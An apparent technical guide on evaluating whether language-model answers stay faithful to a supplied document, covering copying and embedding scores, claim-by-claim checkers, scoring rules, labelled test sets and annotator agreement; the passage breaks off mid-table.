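These percentages correspond to 10, 11, 6 and 3 answers, so the trend is based on few answers. The models also answered from memory, with no document to read, and the researchers checked the answers against known sources and, when unsure, Google. The result therefore concerns factual correctness in models from 2023 and applies to document-grounded answers only by analogy.

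Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, took the six models' answers to the 839 questions in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* and plotted each model's coverage and density next to its hallucination rate. The models that copied more hallucinated less, and the researchers then used prompting and training to encourage copying.

This comparison has only six data points, one per model. A model that copies more may also be more careful in other ways, and the plot cannot show whether a given model's answers are safer when they copy more.

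A simple overlap score has also agreed with people's judgements of individual answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared several automatic scores with human ratings of answers from four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. The best word-matching score was K-Precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied passage, which by that definition is the same as coverage. It agreed with the human ratings nearly as well as GPT-4 did when used as a judge.

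This is partly because additions bring in new words, while contradictions mostly reuse the document's. In the drifted answer, the clause about the reminder email has eleven words, and only "a" also appears in the rules. Since most of the errors in *RAGTruth* were additions, a measure of new wording should track them fairly well.

### Copying as a stand-in for faithfulness

Measuring copying instead of faithfulness is justified only if the two correlate among the answers that a builder has to compare. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested this with human ratings of 16 news summarization systems. For every pair of systems, they checked whether they could use a score to identify the one that people had rated more faithful.

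Across all pairs, density identified the right system 81 percent of the time, slightly better than two models trained specifically to detect unfaithful summaries. Coverage did so only 57 percent of the time. Among systems that reworded more and were already faithful, with a density below 30 and a human rating above 4.5 out of 5, density was right 40 percent of the time and coverage 27 percent, both below the 50 percent expected by chance.

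The high overall figure came largely from easy comparisons between systems that copied a lot and systems that reworded badly. Those systems are old, but this probably matters more now, because builders usually choose between models that all paraphrase well. The amount of copying is a reasonable stand-in for faithfulness when the candidates differ greatly in how much they copy and their errors are mostly additions, but it is a poor way to choose between two systems that paraphrase well.

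The trained detectors' scores correlated more strongly with density (0.59 and 0.76) than with the human ratings (0.36 and 0.38), which suggests that the detectors had partly learned to reward copying. They did no better than density on the faithful, reworded group. When Durmus and colleagues trained a detector to ignore density, its accuracy in that group rose to 59 percent. Tests of more sophisticated checkers should therefore include faithful answers with little copied wording and unfaithful answers with a lot.

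A heavily copied answer can also fail to answer the question. Long and colleagues measured CoCoLex, a method that steers a model towards the document's words as it writes. Its typical response had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50. On *FaithEval*, a test whose texts deliberately contradict common knowledge, only 17.9 percent of its responses contained the expected answer. With an ordinary prompt, the same model had a coverage of 0.55, and 34.2 percent of its responses contained the expected answer. Long and colleagues suggest that CoCoLex was reproducing the text without selecting from it. Such a response may be perfectly faithful, but the reader still has to find the relevant sentence in it.

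### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Comparing meaning in this way partly solves the problem of the faithful paraphrase. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) compared automatic scores with human judgements of whether two answers to a question were equivalent. When the answers had no words in common, scores based on shared words were zero or only very weakly related to the human judgements. Scores from language models, including ones based on embeddings, did much better.

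Two texts can be similar in meaning and still disagree about a crucial fact. Changing "cents" to "dollars" leaves the topic, the style and nearly every word the same. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured the consequences by setting a similarity threshold strict enough to catch about 95 percent of hallucinated answers, then counting the faithful answers it also flagged.

A score that combined embeddings with two other signals flagged no faithful answers as hallucinations when the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions. On *HaluEval*, which contains plausible false answers written by ChatGPT, both the combined score and embeddings alone flagged every faithful answer. On *RAGTruth*, the combined score flagged 88 percent of the faithful answers.

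Lowering the target detection rate from 95 to 80 percent did not help much, as the combined score still flagged 90 percent of the faithful answers in *HaluEval*. GPT-4o-mini, judging the same kind of answers, caught 67 percent of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the faithful answers. Sinha estimates that embeddings would have a false alarm rate of about 78 percent at that detection rate. Embedding similarity can therefore help identify answers about the wrong thing, but it is nearly useless for detecting errors such as a wrong fee.

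### Similarity scores and human ratings

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, July 2026) seems to show the same weakness in newer models. Forty-seven people rated ten systems' answers to 62 questions. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100 (maximum deviation), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.0 and GPT-5.2 about 80.5, a gap of 33.5 points. An automatic score that combined embeddings, shared words, length and other features put the two only 1.2 points apart.

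Participants in the study rated faithfulness by comparing each answer with a single reference answer written by experts, not with a source document, because the systems had none. A correct answer that took another approach could therefore count as a large deviation. Eight of the ten systems received average ratings between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful", which may reflect the use of one reference as much as the answers themselves.

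The contrast between 33.5 and 1.2 points is also less striking than it looks because the two scales differ. All ten systems were within 5.5 points of one another on the automatic score, and Claude came first. The correlations are better evidence. Across the 620 combinations of system and question, deviation correlated at 0.13 with embedding similarity and at 0.12 with word overlap. Both correlations are very weak and have the wrong sign, since people rated the more similar answers slightly worse.

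Word overlap is a better measure in some fields than in others. In *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of legal questions answered from statutory provisions, an answer's word overlap with a reference answer correlated at 0.61 with human scores. Scores from a language model given detailed legal guidelines correlated at 0.85, but an existing model-based faithfulness score correlated at only 0.07. Legal answers often have to repeat the exact terms of a provision, which may be why word overlap was more informative there than in open-ended questions.

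### Screening and tracking style

These measures work best when the amount of copying matters. If a system is supposed to answer only in quotations, any coverage below 1.0 means at least one word came from somewhere else, and the program can list the new words for a person to read. A coverage of 1.0 does not guarantee that the quotations are accurate, as the altered quotation shows, so the program also needs to check that each marked quotation exactly matches the document.

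When a system paraphrases, numbers, names and whole clauses with no counterpart in the document are worth reviewing first. In the drifted answer, a reviewer would find "email" and "reminder" this way, but not the missing reservation condition, because an omission leaves no words to flag.

Grusky and colleagues used coverage and density to show that publications differ in how they copy text into summaries. BuzzFeed's summaries, for example, rarely contained long copied passages. A builder can use the same scores to see whether changing a model or a prompt changes the style of the answers. If average density falls from 12 to 3 on the same questions, the system is quoting less and rewording more. Its answers may be just as faithful, but the builder should check a fresh sample against the document before relying on an error rate measured under the old style.

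## Checking each claim against the document

A checker has to compare meanings, because counting shared words cannot distinguish the drifted answer from the faithful paraphrase. Both reword most of the library's rules. Checkers usually break the answer into claims, which are statements small enough to check one at a time, and compare each claim with the document.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe a simple version with two prompts. The first asks a language model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. The second gives the model the source text and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and then a yes or no for each. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total, which is claim precision. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now lists this measure. A fuller procedure has five steps:

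1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Replace pronouns and other words that depend on context.
3. Find the passages that bear on each claim.
4. Decide how far the document supports each claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

### Splitting the answer

The drifted answer contains five claims.

| Claim | What the rules provide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A member can keep a book for three weeks. | Loans last 21 days. | Supported |
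| A member can renew a loan once. | One renewal, if no other member has reserved the book. | Partly supported |
| After that, a member pays 20 cents a day. | Overdue books cost 20 cents a day. | Supported |
| The charge stops at 5 dollars a book. | The maximum is 5 dollars per book. | Supported |
| The library emails a reminder before the book is due. | Nothing. | Unsupported |

Another checker could reasonably produce a different list. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no clear endpoint. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags contains a claim about each state, but also the claim that California exists. Trivial claims like this raise the score. If a splitter added "the library lends books" and "the library charges for lateness" to the list above, five of seven claims would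 be supported, and claim precision would rise from 0.6 to 0.71 with no change to the answer.

Splitting too little causes the opposite problem. In the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model often accepted an unsplit compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. A checker that treats "three weeks and renew it once" as one claim might find the loan period in the rules and accept the whole claim without support for the renewal.

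People and models also split sentences into claims differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more. Two claim precision figures are therefore comparable only if both use the same splitter.

A condition should stay in the same claim as the statement it limits. The faithful paraphrase tells the member that she can renew a book once "unless someone else has reserved it". If a splitter separates the renewal from its condition, the first part becomes "a member can renew a book once", which is the faulty claim in the drifted answer. The checker must then either penalise both answers or pass both. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this loss of context as a known failure of aggressive splitting.

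Some sentences make no claim about the subject. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypothetical cases as claims can unfairly lower a score. *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the software company Langfuse, excludes hedges and admissions such as "I could not find this in the documentation" from the claims it checks, because penalising them would discourage honest answers. If an answer makes such an admission when the document does contain the information, a completeness score will show the error.

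### Restoring context

A claim taken out of its answer may no longer make sense. For example, the ambiguous "After that" in the drifted answer should become "after the loan and any renewal end", the reading used in the table above.

Claimify, the claim extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, has a separate stage for such ambiguities. It looks for words with an unclear reference and sentences with more than one possible structure, then estimates whether readers given the context would agree on a meaning. If not, it discards the whole sentence. This is sensible when collecting claims to fact-check, but it leaves the vaguest sentences out of a faithfulness score. Counting them in a separate category avoids this.

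Metropolitansky and Larson also propose a test for whether a claim has enough context. In one of their examples, a guest named John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The short claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and reject the claim. They propose writing a second version with as much context as possible, finding evidence for both versions, and treating the missing context as important only if the verdicts differ.

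This step has little measured benefit, at least when the checker already has the right document. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small trained checker, tested the step on seven datasets. GPT-4 rewrote between 11 and 57 percent of the claims in each, but its accuracy as a checker stayed the same, and the small checker's accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that models can often guess the missing context. They still expect the step to matter for search, since a query containing only "it" finds nothing useful.

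### Finding the relevant passages

The library's rules are short enough to give to the checker in full. With a long handbook, a program may have to search for relevant passages or check each claim against one piece of the document at a time. *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported if at least one piece supports it. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) also checks statements against one document at a time, because the documents do not all fit into its model's input.

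This shortcut can reject a sound claim whose support is spread over two pieces of the document. If one page of a handbook gives the loan period and another gives the length of a renewal, neither page alone supports a claim about the total loan time.

A checker can also pass a claim that another passage overrides. The sentence "Members may borrow up to six books" seems to support the claim that a member can borrow an encyclopedia from the reference shelf, but a later sentence excludes reference books. *The Warrant Gap* distinguishes evidence that justifies a claim from evidence that merely accompanies it. It treats support that is overridden by context that is not shown as a separate kind of failure, which its method does not solve. A checker for rules or contracts should therefore also receive the definitions and exceptions that apply to a passage.

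The quality of this matching may explain why researchers disagree about whether splitting helps. *QuanTemp* (2024), a test of real-world claims containing numbers, reports a large gain from splitting. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that dividing numerical claims into yes-or-no questions reduced accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and misled the model. In *MiniCheck*, splitting improved GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered the small checker's by 1.4, and checking cost two to four times as much.

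Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this explanation on 399 complex rumours from Twitter, divided into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked the sentences that bore on each smaller claim. Splitting the rumours helped significantly when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but it did not help, and often made results worse, when they all came with the same set of articles. In the main comparison the model also received the correct verdict on each smaller claim, so the measured gain is an upper limit.

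Splitting an answer into claims shows which claim failed. That is often reason enough for someone who has to repair the system to do it, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

The oldest method still in use is the entailment classifier, a small model that takes a passage and a claim and classifies whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers trained these models mostly on pairs of short texts. SummaC (2022) adapted them to whole documents by comparing the texts sentence by sentence, which makes it hard to recognise support that depends on two sentences together.

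In a question-and-answer check, a program turns part of the answer into a question, such as "How much does an overdue book cost per day?" A model then answers the question from the document, and the program compares the result with the original answer. This exposes the altered quotation, because "20 cents" does not match "20 dollars". The method is much worse at detecting a missing condition, because a question such as "How many times can a member renew a loan?" gets the answer "once" from both the rules and the drifted answer.

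Newer trained checkers give a single score for whether a text supports a claim. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples from many existing datasets. MiniCheck needed only 35,000, because 14,000 of them were designed to be difficult. For one set of these, GPT-4 took each fact in a claim and wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For example, "The loan lasts 21 days" and "The member borrowed the book on 1 March" together support the fact that the book is due on 22 March. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another with one of them missing. Training on such pairs teaches the checker that two nearly identical documents can require opposite verdicts. A second set was made by removing one sentence at a time from real documents.

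The fourth method is to give a language model the document, the claims and instructions, as Ragas does. The model needs no special training, and a builder can change the definition of support by editing the instructions.

In 2024 the best small checker was almost as accurate as the best prompted model. On a collection of ten datasets, *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent for its best model and 75.3 percent for GPT-4. AlignScore scored 70.4 percent, the better version of SummaC 67.9, and QAFactEval, a question-and-answer check, 66.5. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50 percent. Checking all 13,000 claims in the collection cost 24 cents with the small model and 107 dollars with GPT-4.

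Prompted models have since become the better detectors on varied material. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors on six kinds of task. The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, for finding sentences that contain hallucinations. A score falls when a detector misses hallucinations or flags sentences that have none.

| Detector | Training | Average of six tasks | Questions about a supplied text |
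|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | Prompt only | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| RAGTruth detector | Human-marked answers | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| LettuceDetect | The same human-marked answers | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MiniCheck (a larger version) | Synthetic examples | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| AlignScore | Many existing datasets | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The RAGTruth detector and LettuceDetect had both trained on other answers from *RAGTruth*, the source of every question in the last column, which may explain why that column appears to favour them. On a different set of questions, GPT-5-mini scored 0.94 and the RAGTruth detector 0.82. A builder with many labelled answers from their own system might do best to train a detector on them. Without such data, a prompted model that reasons before answering is the safer choice.

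Jing, Billa and Godbout (2025) also found in *On A Scale From 1 to 5* that GPT-4 with a scoring guide judged travel texts accurately, and that entailment classifiers improved when trained on synthetic errors. Small models are still cheaper at high volume. For example, according to its *Faithfulness* documentation, Ragas can use a free classifier from the company Vectara instead of the language model for the verdicts.

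Subtle changes are still the hardest to catch. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the marked passages that GPT-5-mini had missed completely, and it attributed 64 percent of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Among the rest, overgeneralisation was the most common error, ahead of unsupported details. The renewal claim in the drifted answer is an overgeneralisation.

### "Supported" and "not contradicted"

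A claim can lack support without contradicting the document. Evaluation tools differ in how they treat such claims, even when they use the same name for the score. According to its documentation, Ragas counts a claim only if a reader could infer it from the supplied text. By default, DeepEval's *Faithfulness* measure counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the text. The *Faithfulness Metric* in DeepEvalEx, a version of DeepEval for another programming language, gives each claim a verdict of "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know) and counts both "yes" and "idk" as faithful.

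Under this rule, the invented reminder email passes because nothing in the library's rules contradicts it. The drifted answer scores 0.8 if the judge model counts the missing reservation condition as a contradiction, and 1.0 if it does not. According to DeepEval's FAQ, a true claim absent from the text counts as unfaithful, but this does not follow from the default rule. An optional setting stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful.

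Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show that the weaker test can be misleading. They compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions and scored the answers with DeepEval, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved passages, but rose to 0.978 when they supplied none.

Bal and Puhan correctly call this an artefact of the measure, because the answers had no text to contradict. If the measure had instead tested whether the text supported each claim, any answer that made a claim would have scored zero. Without the text, the score for whether the answers addressed the questions fell from at least 0.658 to 0.287.

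An empty document is easy to notice, but a search that returns passages on the wrong topic can have the same effect. Those passages contradict very little, so a system with a broken search can look faithful. When users have been promised answers from the document alone, the score should require the document to support each claim.

Separate verdicts for unsupported and contradicted claims still help in fixing a system. TempoEval's *Temporal Faithfulness*, which checks dates and durations, uses four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. *MiniCheck* combines the last two because contradictions were rare in its data. The combined verdict is enough for a score, but it doesn't show whether the system is adding material or misreading the document.

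### Inference, common knowledge and numbers

A document can support a claim that is worded differently. In the Ragas documentation, "Einstein was born in Germany" counts as supported by a text that calls him "German-born". In another example, the answer gives the date of the first Super Bowl, while the text gives the same date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game". The answer receives full marks, although a reader has to know that both names refer to the same event.

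A workable rule is to allow whatever the document's intended readers all know about language, measurement and the calendar, but no outside facts about the case itself. This rule allows "three weeks" but not the reminder email. Langfuse recommends putting both parts of such a rule in the judge model's prompt, because judge models tend to accept true statements that the text does not support and may reject good paraphrases unless told to allow them.

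Checking numbers takes more than matching digits. An answer that replaces "30 days" with "a month" can change the meaning, since a month's notice given on 1 February is only 28 days in most years. Checking a calculation also requires finding every rule that applies. If a library charges 20 cents a day for late books, up to a maximum of 5 dollars, a checker that finds only the daily charge would wrongly approve a 6-dollar fine for a book that is 30 days late.

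*QuanTemp* found that claims comparing quantities are especially hard to check, because the checker has to separate the quantities and then reason about them together. A safer method is to have the model identify the quantities and the rule that connects them, and then use ordinary code to do the arithmetic.

### Combining the verdicts

The drifted answer has three supported claims, one partly supported claim about renewal and one unsupported claim. Strict scoring counts only the supported claims, which gives 3/5 = 0.6. Lenient scoring also counts the renewal claim, which gives 4/5 = 0.8. LatticeFlow's *RAG Faithfulness* measure gives half credit for partial support, so the result would be 3.5/5 = 0.7.

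A stricter approach scores whole sentences or whole answers. *MiniCheck* accepts a sentence only if the document supports every fact in it. Neither sentence of the drifted answer passes, because one contains the unconditional renewal and the other contains the email, so an all-or-nothing score for the answer is 0. DeepEval calls its all-or-nothing setting "strict mode", which is easily confused with strict scoring of individual claims.

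These choices can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose two systems each give ten answers of five claims, and each makes ten unsupported claims, for a claim precision of 0.8. If the first system makes one unsupported claim in every answer and the second makes all ten in two answers, the first has no fully supported answers and the second has eight.

All-or-nothing scores also fall as answers get longer. If each claim independently has a 98 percent chance of being supported, a five-claim answer passes 90 percent of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 67 percent. It is best to report both strict claim precision and the share of answers with no unsupported claims.

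Neither figure shows what an answer leaves out. To measure completeness, the evaluator lists the facts that a good answer needs, preferably before seeing any answers, and checks how many the answer conveys. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a similar pair of scores. It measures faithfulness by precision against the supplied text, and correctness by recall, the share of expected statements that the answer covers.

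Answering the member's question requires five facts: the loan period, the single renewal, the reservation condition, the daily charge and the cap. The drifted answer conveys all of them except the reservation condition.

| Answer | Claims | Strict precision | Lenient precision | All-or-nothing | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted answer | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
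| Drifted answer | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Altered quotation | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Short answer | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Unlike the word counts, these scores separate the faithful paraphrase from the drifted answer. The short answer has perfect precision but conveys only one of the five needed facts. Completeness depends on which facts the evaluator considers necessary. If the evaluator decided that the member had not asked about renewals, three facts would remain, and the drifted answer's completeness would rise to 1.0.

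Es and colleagues score answer relevance without such a list. A model generates questions that the answer would fit, and the score is their similarity to the real question, measured with embeddings. The short answer might lead the model to generate "How long can I keep a book?", which resembles only half of what the member asked. The score can indicate that an answer is incomplete, but not which fact is missing.

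All of these scores treat every claim as equally important. The altered quotation has a precision of 0.5 because its cap is correct, even though it would lead a member to believe she will be charged 20 dollars a day. Lenient scoring is particularly risky when a condition protects someone. Suppose a drug leaflet specifies one tablet a day, or half a tablet for patients with kidney disease. An answer that gives only "one tablet a day" is partly supported and gets credit under lenient scoring, but it doubles the dose for those patients.

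It is clearer to report the number of serious errors separately than to give them more weight in an overall score. The weights would be arbitrary, and enough harmless claims could still outweigh a dangerous one. The evaluator should decide in advance which errors are serious, such as wrong doses, deadlines, charges and entitlements.

When a checker is uncertain about a claim, an "unsure" verdict that sends the claim to a person is better than a forced yes or no. Akhter and colleagues found that a checker's errors damaged the final verdict less when it abstained on a doubtful claim than when it confidently chose the wrong label.

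### The Ragas measure in a public-sector benchmark

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, used the Ragas measure to help German public authorities choose language models. The researchers gave 39 models questions together with the text needed to answer them. GPT-4o Mini then extracted the claims from each answer and checked whether the text supported them.

Of the questions, 4,710 were about Wikipedia passages, 72 were about public administration documents, and 129 came from ministries' FAQ pages about three laws. Each of the three sources counted equally towards a model's average score. These averages ranged from 0.20 for Smollm2 1.7B, a very small model, to 0.83 for Mixtral 8x22B. The largest models all scored between 0.77 and 0.83.

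Those figures depend heavily on which inferences the judge model accepts. Dalerci and colleagues had three judge models score the same 200 answers, then examined those on which the judges differed widely. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score on 90 percent of these. It rejected answers unless the text stated a causal link explicitly, and sometimes rejected answers identical to the reference answer. Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences from the same texts. Across all 200 answers, GPT-4o Mini's average score was 0.823 and Mistral Large 3's was 0.898, a gap wider than the range among the largest models.

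Dalerci and colleagues argue that a strict judge may suit public administration, and they treat the scores as a coarse indicator. However, a strict judge can penalize suitable answers to the legal questions, because the prompt asked models to make the law understandable to citizens, which requires rewording. Average faithfulness on these questions was only 0.54, compared with 0.76 on each of the other two sets. Dalerci and colleagues suggest several causes, including the length of the laws, legal terms that models may paraphrase, and reference answers that the supplied text may not fully support. The score alone does not distinguish rejected claims that were errors from those that were plain-language explanations the prompt had requested.

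## Building a labelled test set and testing the checker

The judge models in the German benchmark scored the same answers differently, and the scores alone don't show which judge was more accurate. To find out how well a judge works on a particular document, a builder needs a test set containing questions about the document, a system's answers, and labels from people who have compared those answers with the text.

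### Choosing questions and answers

The questions should include some that the document answers fully, some it answers partly and some it doesn't answer at all. The library's rules provide an example of each.

| Question | What the rules provide | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| What does a late book cost? | 20 cents a day, up to 5 dollars per book | The charge and the cap |
| How long can I keep a book if I renew it? | 21 days and one conditional renewal, but no length for the renewal | The loan period, the renewal and its condition, and an admission that the rules don't give the renewal's length |
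| Will you remind me before a book is due? | Nothing | An admission that the rules don't mention reminders |

Questions that the document only partly answers are easy to forget, but they are a good test because the model has relevant text to write from and may make up the rest. Real enquiries are the best source of these questions, because someone who writes questions while reading the document will mostly ask things it answers and reuse its wording.

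A builder can also make questions unanswerable by removing text. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own papers. They took questions the system had answered correctly and removed the source paper from the collection. The system then declined about nine in ten of them with two of the models, and eight in ten with a smaller third model. The earlier correct answers serve as a control, showing that the system doesn't simply refuse everything. They also had to cut off internet access so that the system couldn't find the answers elsewhere.

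With a single document, the builder can delete one rule instead. Without the sentence on overdue books, the library's rules no longer contain the answer to the question about fines. In a long handbook, the builder must also check that no other page repeats the rule.

The answers should come from the system under test and preferably a few others, so that the judge is tested on more than one system's mistakes. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected ten models' summaries of each of 75 short passages. They chose passages where automatic detectors had disagreed about the summaries, so that annotators would not spend time on obvious cases.

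That works well for testing a judge, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. Even GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate, produced clear and unacceptable hallucinations in 40 percent of these summaries. A builder who wants to do both should estimate the rate from a random sample of answers, test the judge on a separate set of hard cases, and report the two results separately.

### Documents generated from known facts

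Labelling by hand is slow. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids it by starting from the facts instead of the documents. Roig works at the company Kamiwaza AI and calls the method RIKER. It has four steps:

1. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as the parties, dates and rent of a lease.
2. It writes documents from templates that vary the style and the order of sections. No language model takes part.
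3. It generates questions and their correct answers from the same database.
4. It compares each system's answers with the database, using exact matches for names and allowing for different number formats.

The same people and companies appear in the leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, so some questions require several documents, such as how many leases one landlord has. About a tenth of the questions have no answer because they ask about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular lease lacks, such as a pet deposit. If a system gives a specific answer about a company that doesn't exist, no judge has to decide whether the answer is invented, because it must be.

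The results show that finding facts and declining to invent them are separate abilities. Given about 32,000 tokens of documents, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91.4 percent of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 40.9 percent of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3-Coder-480B answered fewer single-document questions correctly, 84.5 percent, but invented answers to only 6.8 percent of the unanswerable questions.

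The invention rates come from only about 11 questions, each asked eight times. With 128,000 tokens of documents and a larger set of questions, Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell to 9.6 percent. It seems unlikely that the extra text lowered the rate, so the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference.

Roig treats success on these tests as necessary, because a system that fails on tidy synthetic documents will also fail on real ones, but not as sufficient. The method scores short answers in a prescribed format, so it can detect a wrong rent. It isn't designed to detect a dropped condition or a friendly extra sentence in a free-form reply, so checking for those still requires labels.

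A builder with a real document can use part of the idea by changing values in a test copy. If the copy sets the fine at 35 cents and the system still answers "20 cents", the answer did not come from the copy.

### Writing the labelling rules

Annotators need written rules that first state whether the labels measure faithfulness or factual correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters, using 900 answers to general knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. The two criteria give different labels when an answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks.

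The human labels in this study measured factual correctness. Many automatic labellers effectively tested for faithfulness to the reference instead and flagged too many answers. Changing the judge's prompt to target factual correctness brought its verdicts closer to the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model.

Those questions had no source document. Answers drawn from a document should usually be judged on faithfulness to it rather than on truth, so the same mismatch can occur in reverse. If annotators label faithfulness but the judge is prompted to check whether the answer is "accurate", the judge may pass true additions that are not in the document.

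The rules for the library's test set might be:

- Label each claim supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted, using only the document.
- Accept restatements such as "three weeks" for "21 days", but no outside facts about the library, even true ones.
- Label a claim partly supported if it omits a condition that limits it.
- Check an admission that the rules lack something against the list of facts the answer needs.
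- If unsure, choose "unsure" and write down why.

Annotators can label spans, meaning the exact words at fault, or whole claims. In *FaithBench* they marked each suspect span, chose a label and wrote a note explaining it, while a tool highlighted the sentences in the passage that were closest in meaning. Spans show where an error is without anyone having to split the answer into claims first. But their boundaries are often unclear, which Huang and Lane name as one of the problems in testing detectors. In the drifted answer, one annotator might mark "renew it once" and another only "once".

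Claims are usually more practical to label for question answering, because the labels then match what a claim-based judge produces. Both annotators must work from the same list of claims. Checking each answer against a separate list of the facts it needs will catch omissions.

A pilot usually exposes problems in the rules. In a pilot on 30 summaries, Bao and colleagues found that some passages used European sports terms the annotators didn't know and others contradicted themselves, so they removed those passages. Someone testing a system on their own handbook can't remove passages, so they need an annotator who knows the subject and a rule for which of two conflicting passages takes precedence.

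Two people should then label every answer independently and discuss their disagreements afterwards. The *FaithBench* annotators did this in two rounds and were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, but rose considerably after discussion. Both figures are worth reporting, because first-round agreement shows how clear the rules are to someone working alone, while agreement after discussion may partly reflect one annotator persuading another.

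### How far people agree

The percentage of matching labels can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 answers as unfaithful, but only 5 answers are marked by both. They disagree on 10 answers and so agree on 90 percent, even though each found only half of the errors the other found.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

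alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.10. If all 200 labels, of which 20 are "unfaithful", were paired at random, about 18 percent of the pairs would disagree. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45.

*FaithBench* adds two classes, benign and questionable, to the usual choice between faithful and hallucinated. An unwanted hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. A benign one is clearly absent from the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. A questionable case is one that people might reasonably classify differently. Each summary gets the most serious label that an annotator gave any part of it.

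| Classes compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Annotators agreed fairly well on clear cases but much less when grey cases were included, even though most were experts in hallucination detection. The summaries were also deliberately difficult, so annotators should agree more on ordinary answers. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators labelled 300 answers as hallucinated or not, with no grey classes and with permission to consult outside sources. They reached 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people.

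Model rankings can change depending on how an evaluator treats the grey classes. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 48 percent and tied for third of ten models. When questionable and benign ones also counted, its rate rose to 83 percent and it fell to seventh. A builder whose system must answer from the document alone should count benign additions as errors, but label them separately to show how many of the errors are benign.

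### Summaries that are mostly right

Two annotators can agree and both miss an error, particularly if they give one label to a whole text. Under the usual strict definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people's labels follow that definition.

Their four benchmarks had only one label per summary, so they had five open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence. They then combined the verdicts in two ways. The minimum follows the strict definition and is 1 only if every sentence passes. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0.67. If the human labels correlate better with the mean, the annotators probably passed summaries that were mostly right.

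The correlations in the table are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The last two columns describe a manual check of summaries that people had labelled faithful but that all five judges had flagged as having at least one unsupported sentence.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges favouring the mean | Faithful-labelled summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
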